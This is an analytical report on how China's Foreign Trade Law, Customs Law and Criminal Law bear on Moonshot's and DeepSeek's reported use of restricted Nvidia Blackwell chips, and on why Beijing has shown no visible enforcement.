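Article 18 lists the reasons the state may ban or restrict an import, including national security and building up a particular domestic industry. Under the old text, the state could restrict imports to build up an industry but could not ban them. The new text also allows bans, so Beijing could lawfully ban Blackwell chips simply to help Huawei.

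To ban or restrict imports, the commerce ministry and other departments would normally publish a list of the goods under Article 20. They may also temporarily ban goods that are not on the list, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Importers of restricted goods need a licence or a share of a quota.

No known published list includes Nvidia's data-centre chips. Customs reportedly bans the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, by name, but Global Trade Alert classifies even that type of trade measure as "Instrument unclear".

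### What counts as smuggling in China

American accounts of chip smuggling usually refer to exports that break US law, but Article 82 of China's Customs Law defines smuggling as evading Chinese customs supervision, duties, or bans and restrictions. Sabio (2025) provides an English translation in *Customs Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2021)*. WIPO Lex, a United Nations database, lists the 2021 amendment as the latest in its entry *中华人民共和国海关法* (2021).

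A Blackwell server can therefore be illegal to export under US law and legal to import under Chinese law. In July 2025, lawyers told the Financial Times that people could legally receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips in China if they paid the border tariffs, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Tom's Hardware, which later accused Moonshot, wrote in its summary of that story, *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, that China had no restrictions like the American ones. Customs began its port inspections that autumn, so the lawyers might be more cautious now.

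An importer can still break the law by making a false declaration, such as describing a Blackwell server as a cheaper machine to reduce the duty or as a different product to get past inspectors. Article 86 of the Customs Law allows a fine for an inaccurate declaration even when it does not amount to smuggling. Customs officers may check an importer's books for three years after releasing the goods, so they could still investigate a server that arrived in 2025.

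They have used this approach against at least one company. Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling* reported that customs was investigating whether equipment installed at the Shanghai Futures Exchange by Tower Research, an American trading firm, matched its declaration. The Financial Times described the investigation as part of the new import checks.

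Under the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (official translation, China Daily, 2020), the penalties for smuggling depend on whether the goods were banned. Smuggling banned goods that the law does not list separately can bring up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. For goods that are not banned, the sentence depends mainly on how much duty the smuggler evaded, and the maximum is life imprisonment. Courts can fine a company and imprison the people responsible.

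### When a buyer or a renter is liable

A company can be guilty of smuggling without importing anything. Article 155 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who illegally buys banned goods directly from a smuggler. It also covers direct purchases of other smuggled goods if their value is "relatively large". A server costing millions of yuan would presumably qualify. The customs penalty rules, as translated on WIPO Lex, require the buyer to have acted "knowingly". These provisions would not normally apply to a company that buys from an intermediate dealer rather than directly from the smuggler.

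The Qingyang deal that Stan describes came too late for K3, but it illustrates how this might work. If the drinks company smuggled the servers it sold to Lingmeixin, and Lingmeixin knew, Lingmeixin could be liable as a direct buyer. If someone else smuggled them and the drinks company resold them, Lingmeixin would be an indirect buyer. Moonshot allegedly rented the servers rather than buying them.

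None of these provisions mentions renting. But under Article 156, anyone who colludes with smugglers and gives them loans, funds, storage or similar help is an accomplice. Prosecutors might have a case if Moonshot had agreed to pay in advance for servers that it knew someone would smuggle, but no report describes such an agreement. The article would be much harder to apply to ordinary rent for servers already running in a data centre.

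Even a developer that innocently rents smuggled servers could lose them in the middle of a training run, because customs has to confiscate smuggled goods when it handles a case itself.

Renting chips abroad would most likely count as international trade in services. The Foreign Trade Law also lets the state ban or restrict such trade. A company that broke such a ban or restriction could lose its illegal gains and, if they were at least 500,000 yuan, be fined one to five times those gains. Beijing therefore probably has the legal power to stop Chinese developers from renting Nvidia chips in Thailand.

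### Whether an unpublished instruction can create an offence

A company that ignores a private instruction, such as the September 2025 order Bloomberg reported, may anger the government but doesn't necessarily commit an offence.

A State Council regulation on trade in goods limits how officials can restrict imports. The Chinese text is in Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *中华人民共和国货物进出口管理条例*, though the government has since amended the regulation. Article 4 forbids anyone to impose import bans or restrictions beyond those in laws and administrative regulations. Article 8 requires the authorities to publish the list of banned imports. An English version that Beijing submitted to Australia, Government of China's *Regulation on the Administration of the Import and Export of Goods*, shows that the rules apply to goods crossing China's customs boundary.

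On a plain reading, then, the Cyberspace Administration can't make importing a chip an offence by telling companies in a meeting not to buy it. It is also the wrong agency to issue an import ban. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation* explains that the Foreign Trade Law gives this power to the commerce ministry, which the reports don't identify as the source of any of the Nvidia restrictions.

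But a measure unknown to the public might still have legal force in two ways. One is a temporary ban, which Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law requires the State Council to approve but does not expressly require anyone to publish. If Beijing has quietly banned Blackwell chips this way, importing one could be an offence without outsiders knowing. The customs list that names the gaming card may rest on such a decision.

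The other possibility comes from the recent revision, which allows the state to take "other necessary measures" besides bans and restrictions. The law firm Covington calls this a catch-all power in *China amends Foreign Trade Law to expand countermeasure toolkit* (2026). The clause is in a paragraph about technology, but its wording does not clearly exclude goods, so the ministry might try to apply it to chips. Article 73 provides penalties for failing to carry out such measures, but it is uncertain whether a private instruction from another regulator would qualify as one. The press accounts of these instructions also do not name Moonshot as a recipient.

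For Moonshot, the risk from unpublished guidance is therefore mainly political. Officials can hold up a shipment or delay a permit without proving an offence. The Foreign Trade Law allows a company to challenge trade officials' decisions in court, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer not to.

### The five reported routes

| Route | Did a chip enter the mainland? | Who would be the importer? | Chinese measure that might apply | Missing evidence |
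|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell servers owned by two Chinese companies | Probably, but no one has published the location | The owners or their suppliers | Smuggling law, if someone evaded customs; an unpublished ban; guidance for state-funded data centres | Location, customs declarations, and what Moonshot knew |
| GB300 servers that Moonshot allegedly acquired | Unknown | Moonshot or its seller | Smuggling law, including the rule on direct buyers; an unpublished ban | Contract, delivery address and customs declaration |
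| GB300s in Thailand | No | No one | No known import measure; data-export rules may apply | The operator, and whether Moonshot used the chips for K3 |
| Alibaba's cluster | Unknown | Alibaba or its supplier | The January 2026 customs order, if these were H200s that arrived later | Chip model, location and date of import |
| H20s for inference | Probably | Cloud companies or their suppliers | Guidance against new H20 purchases from mid-2025 | The owner and the date of purchase |

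Moonshot could not have broken an import rule by using chips that stayed in Thailand. It could have broken data rules by sending Chinese users' data there without permission, but no one has reported that it did.

There is also no sign that Moonshot's use of H20s broke the rules. The 2025 instructions discouraged new purchases of the chip, and the guidance for state-funded data centres binds their owners, not their customers.

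Alibaba's cluster is harder to assess because The Next Web found its location unclear and Alibaba denies that it contains H200s. If it uses H800s imported while Nvidia could still sell them, there would be no obvious problem in either country. No known Chinese customs order named the H200 before January 2026, so an earlier import could have been legal in China if the importer declared it properly. If the import was illegal, Alibaba or its supplier would be responsible.

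The two Chinese companies' Blackwell servers fit the accusation best. If the servers are in mainland China, someone imported them, and no report describes an official approval. The importer may have evaded customs or an unpublished ban, or it may have declared the servers honestly and paid the duty. In each case, Moonshot appears to have been a customer of the companies that owned them.

Only Kratsios's claim that Moonshot "acquired" GB300 servers could mean that the company itself imported them or bought them directly. That claim has the least published support, and even if it is true, Moonshot could have acquired the servers for a data centre abroad.

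### What "circumvented" can mean

The best defence of Tom's Hardware's wording is that a company can circumvent a control without breaking a law. Beijing limits Nvidia imports so that developers will turn to Chinese chips. A developer that rents Blackwell servers in the mainland escapes that pressure, and the rent it pays makes it more profitable to import more of these servers. Customs had also reportedly widened its checks to catch smuggled high-end chips, so officials were trying to keep out this kind of hardware.

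If The Information's sources are right and the two data centres are in mainland China, this argument shows that chips got past Beijing's policy and that Moonshot benefited, but not that Moonshot was responsible for importing them. It also oversimplifies Beijing's aim, since officials were reportedly preparing to let leading AI companies import H200s for training.

The case against the wording is that most readers will take it as an accusation of wrongdoing, and nothing published supports that accusation under Chinese law. No report identifies Moonshot as the consignee of a shipment or describes it buying from a smuggler. Tom's Hardware doesn't name any Chinese rule that the company broke, and neither do the published summaries of The Information's report. OODA Loop's summary mentions only US regulations.

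That is enough to reject the claim as a statement about Moonshot's legal conduct, but not to clear the company. A customs declaration in Moonshot's name would show that it had imported a chip, but investigators would still need to find a false statement, unpaid duty or a ban in force at the time. A contract with a smuggler could implicate Moonshot even if the declaration named another company.

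## How Beijing treats companies that use restricted chips

No known report in Chinese or English describes mainland authorities seizing Nvidia data-centre chips, or prosecuting, fining or formally warning a Chinese company for using them. No Chinese official is known to have said whether Moonshot's hardware complied with Chinese rules. Officials may still have acted without publicity, since they handle much of their chip policy in private.

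### What customs has done

The closest Beijing has come to enforcement against Chinese AI companies is a customs check of old import declarations, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Such checks can lead to fines, but customs has not announced any results.

Press reports name only one target of those checks, the American trading firm Tower Research, over hardware worth about $17 million, according to Tom's Hardware. The Financial Times, not customs, made the case public, so a Chinese AI company could be under a similar investigation without outsiders knowing.

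Mainland customs seizes ordinary graphics cards. Zuhair's *Chinese Customs Intercepts GPU Smuggling Attempt, Capturing 44 “Refurbished” GPUs* describes a case in which smugglers planned to sell used cards as new, and says the usual motive is to avoid tax. Hong Kong Customs, a separate service, stopped a car heading for Shenzhen on 28 July 2026 with about 225,000 electronic chips in the boot. They were worth about HK$6.25 million, or less than HK$30 each, so they can't have been AI accelerators.

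Other Asian authorities have announced bigger cases. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, over the illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). That is four times the number of servers in the Qingyang deal. Two months later, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

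Malaysia introduced its permit rule for American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington to stop the chips from reaching China. Beijing has no reason to enforce American export rules, so China would be expected to have fewer cases than Malaysia even if Chinese customs officers were just as strict.

Chinese officials may have fined or warned individual companies without announcing it. A broad crackdown would be harder to hide, because seizing thousands of servers would interrupt training runs and alarm lenders. But banks were still accepting Blackwell hardware as collateral in the second half of 2026.

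### State buyers of American-restricted chips

Some Chinese state organisations buy chips that Washington has banned, and the purchases are on record. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without recognised credentials. Chinese customs was stepping up port inspections during the same months.

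Reuters found similar purchases in procurement notices, according to DW. Beihang University, which has close ties to the military, announced in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, a chip from the generation before Hopper. Harbin Institute of Technology had announced a server with eight A100s in July 2025. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies behind such purchases.

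The university records are weak evidence of whether officials would accept a new shipment of Blackwell servers. A university that published the name of the chip it used probably did not expect its own government to punish it. However, no known Chinese measure names the A100, and dealers may have had these chips in China for years.

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October 2026 that the Israeli security firm Lava had detected 32 of these chips in the network. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. China Telecom sells network connections to other businesses, so the chips could belong to a customer.

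### What officials have said about Moonshot

In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House made accusations against Moonshot about both copying and chips. Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Liu said that China respects intellectual property and that Americans should stop discrediting its AI industry, but his explanation did not address chips.

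The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). A reporter had asked about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The spokesperson said that the American accusations lacked evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests. The spokesperson did not mention Nvidia, chips or import rules.

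The ministry with the legal power to ban imports defended Moonshot's industry while many claims about Moonshot's chips were appearing in the press. The defence doesn't amount to clearance, because the ministry was answering a question about something else.

Officials have responded similarly to other American accusations. In August 2025, after the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told Washington to protect the lawful rights of Chinese citizens. CGTN's *China opposes U.S. politicizing, weaponizing of trade, tech issues* (2025) reports no comment from him on whether the shipments broke Chinese law. In April 2026, he called American claims about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless", according to China Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

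If Beijing announced that Moonshot had broken a Chinese rule on chip imports, it would confirm Washington's claim that banned hardware had reached China. Officials would probably stay quiet in public for this diplomatic reason, even if they were angry with the company.

### The reports about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a better test of Beijing's attitude than Moonshot is, because it reportedly runs its own Blackwell chips in mainland China, whereas Moonshot reportedly rented most of the chips it used.

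In a paper on its V3.2 model, published on 2 December 2025, DeepSeek said it planned to use more computing power for pre-training. The sources who told The Information that month about its several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips described an elaborate method, which Tom's Hardware summarises:

1. Shell companies bought Nvidia servers and installed them in a data centre in Southeast Asia.
2. Contractors working for the server makers inspected the site and confirmed that it complied with export rules.
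3. Smugglers then took the data centre apart and carried the servers into China in suitcases. They preferred eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks, which are much harder to hide.

Nvidia called smuggling of this kind "far-fetched".

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American hardware, according to the Reuters story in Arab News. The official did not say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

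The official's statement supports The Information's report only if it was based on separate evidence, such as intelligence, but it could have relied on some of the same sources. Neither account cites a published document.

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and the "expansive use of export controls", according to Deccan Herald. In the quoted remarks, the embassy neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had the chips, and it did not mention Chinese import limits.

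There is no report that Beijing punished DeepSeek. In July, according to Feng, it was among the first companies that officials told about the coming H200 approvals. Officials may not have believed the American claim. If they believed it, they did not think it disqualified DeepSeek from importing more Nvidia chips, and they may have hoped that a legal supply would make smuggled chips less attractive.

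DeepSeek is also useful to Beijing as a user of Huawei chips. It tried to train on them when the authorities asked, and there is no sign that they penalized it for returning to Nvidia when that failed. It is also planning the 160,000-chip Huawei cluster that TechNode reported, so punishing it over a few thousand Blackwells would put one of Huawei's most important customers at risk.

### Why there has been no visible punishment

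There are four plausible explanations, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What officials would be expected to do | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| They tolerate restricted chips so that leading developers can keep up | Leave the best laboratories alone but act against others that have the same chips | An order to leave a laboratory alone, or a case in which customs found its chips and let them through |
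| Agencies want different things | Treat the same chip differently depending on the ministry or province | A dispute between agencies over a particular company |
| Customs cannot catch everything | Seize some shipments, and act whenever they learn of others | More seizures as inspections increase |
| The policy is aimed at large legal purchases | Block big orders from Nvidia and give small covert supplies a low priority | Firm limits on new mass-market Nvidia chips while Blackwell servers remain in use |

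Tom's Hardware called it "an open secret" in China that leading companies have Blackwell chips. It added that "some have theorized" that officials deliberately ignore this so that companies like Moonshot can catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not name anyone who holds this theory or give evidence for it, and no Chinese official has confirmed it.

Officials would have a motive. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, as saying that American controls had limited Chinese laboratories' computing power and that "they talk about it all the time". Beijing's offer of H200s for training suggests that it accepts that the laboratories' computing power is limited, and its treatment of DeepSeek is consistent with that.

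The stock of H200s in Hong Kong is evidence against this theory. If officials mainly wanted to help China's laboratories, they could admit these chips, which are legal under American rules and far cheaper than smuggled Blackwells. They might prefer smuggling because it helps a few rich laboratories without flooding a market they want to reserve for Huawei, but that plan is much more complicated than simply ignoring the smuggling. The universities' purchases don't fit the theory well either, since a few A100s do nothing to help China catch up with Anthropic.

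Officials also have less reason than before to think that Nvidia chips are essential. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that Meituan's training of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese hardware "would have been inconceivable in October 2022". But Meituan's model trails the best ones, so officials may still think that companies need Nvidia chips to train the most capable models.

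Chinese government bodies do not all have the same aims. The Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, while Beijing's city government celebrated K3 and a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai agency financed a Blackwell server. State telecom companies were speeding up their use of domestic chips, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). China Mobile plans a national AI computing network that will use only Chinese chips. If the B300s on China Telecom's network belong to China Telecom, the policy is inconsistent even within the state-owned telecom industry.

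Nobody has reported a dispute between agencies over Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Financial Times described customs and the Cyberspace Administration as working together on the port inspections. The rapid changes in the H200 policy in January 2026 could have come from rival agencies or from a single group of leaders changing its mind.

Limited customs capacity must explain part of the record. Smugglers can divide servers into small loads or give them false labels, as in the Malaysian case, and officers can open only a small share of the goods passing through Chinese ports. But stopping even 1 per cent of the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times estimated for three months of 2025 would have produced seizures worth $10 million, almost as much as the Malaysian shipment that made international news. Customs therefore either caught very little or did not publicise what it caught.

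Officials would not need many inspectors to find the chips after they arrive. AI servers use a lot of electricity, and some are listed in loan records with their model and address. Officials could start with those records and ask the owners for their customs papers, but there is no report that anyone has done so.

The fourth explanation accounts for more of the record. Beijing has acted hardest against chips that Nvidia could sell openly in large numbers. Smuggling at the rate the Financial Times estimated would come to about $4 billion a year, compared with the $54 billion of H200s that Chinese companies ordered around the end of 2025. Smuggled chips also cost more, so they threaten Huawei's sales less. Officials with limited time would have reason to deal with the large legal orders first.

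This explanation holds only if covert supplies are small. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", but it has an interest in saying so. If SemiAnalysis is right that smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips, that is at least as many as the 200,000 H200s Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. The explanation also fits poorly with Beijing's defence of foreign rentals, which let Chinese companies depend on Nvidia on a large scale. The reported port checks for smuggled high-end chips suggest that officials did not ignore smuggling altogether.

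Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials deliberately tolerate smuggling or just give enforcement a low priority. Growth in smuggling would help distinguish the two, because it would give officials a reason to crack down unless they wanted their laboratories to have the chips. Nvidia also plans to ship the RTX Pro 5500 in early 2027. If customs blocks that card but continues to leave Blackwell servers alone, the case for the fourth explanation will be stronger.

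### Companies without money or connections

Loose enforcement helps companies that can afford the chips. Downing put the black-market price of a B300 system at $2.8 million in November 2026, close to what Reuters' source said sellers were asking for a Blackwell server. At that price, a start-up could buy seven servers, or 56 chips, for $20 million. Moonshot raised a hundred times that sum in its May funding round.

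The legal route favours the same companies. All the firms named in reports about H200 approvals are large technology groups or, like DeepSeek, nationally famous. Other companies can ask for approval, but they have to persuade officials that a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, without knowing how officials decide. Orders for Chinese chips were also several months behind, according to The Information's anonymous researcher, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

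The risk is also unevenly spread. A well-funded laboratory can rent restricted servers, leaving the owner to answer for how they entered the country. The owner may be a small trading company, like the drone distributor in Qingyang, with its money tied up in a few machines. If customs confiscated them, the laboratory would lose computing time, but the owner could go bankrupt.

Enforcement in other countries can also hurt Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, had invoices for about 300 servers with banned AI chips, worth $92 million. Dell, one of the manufacturers, said it had no record of the alleged sales. Sharetronic's shares fell sharply after an arrest in the American case over smuggled Super Micro servers. No Chinese penalty had been reported.

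Companies that officials leave alone now cannot count on this lasting. Customs can look back three years, so a company that falls out of favour in 2028 could face questions about servers it imported in 2026. A large group may be able to settle such a problem privately with officials it already knows. A small company is safer adapting a model that others have published than training a large one itself.
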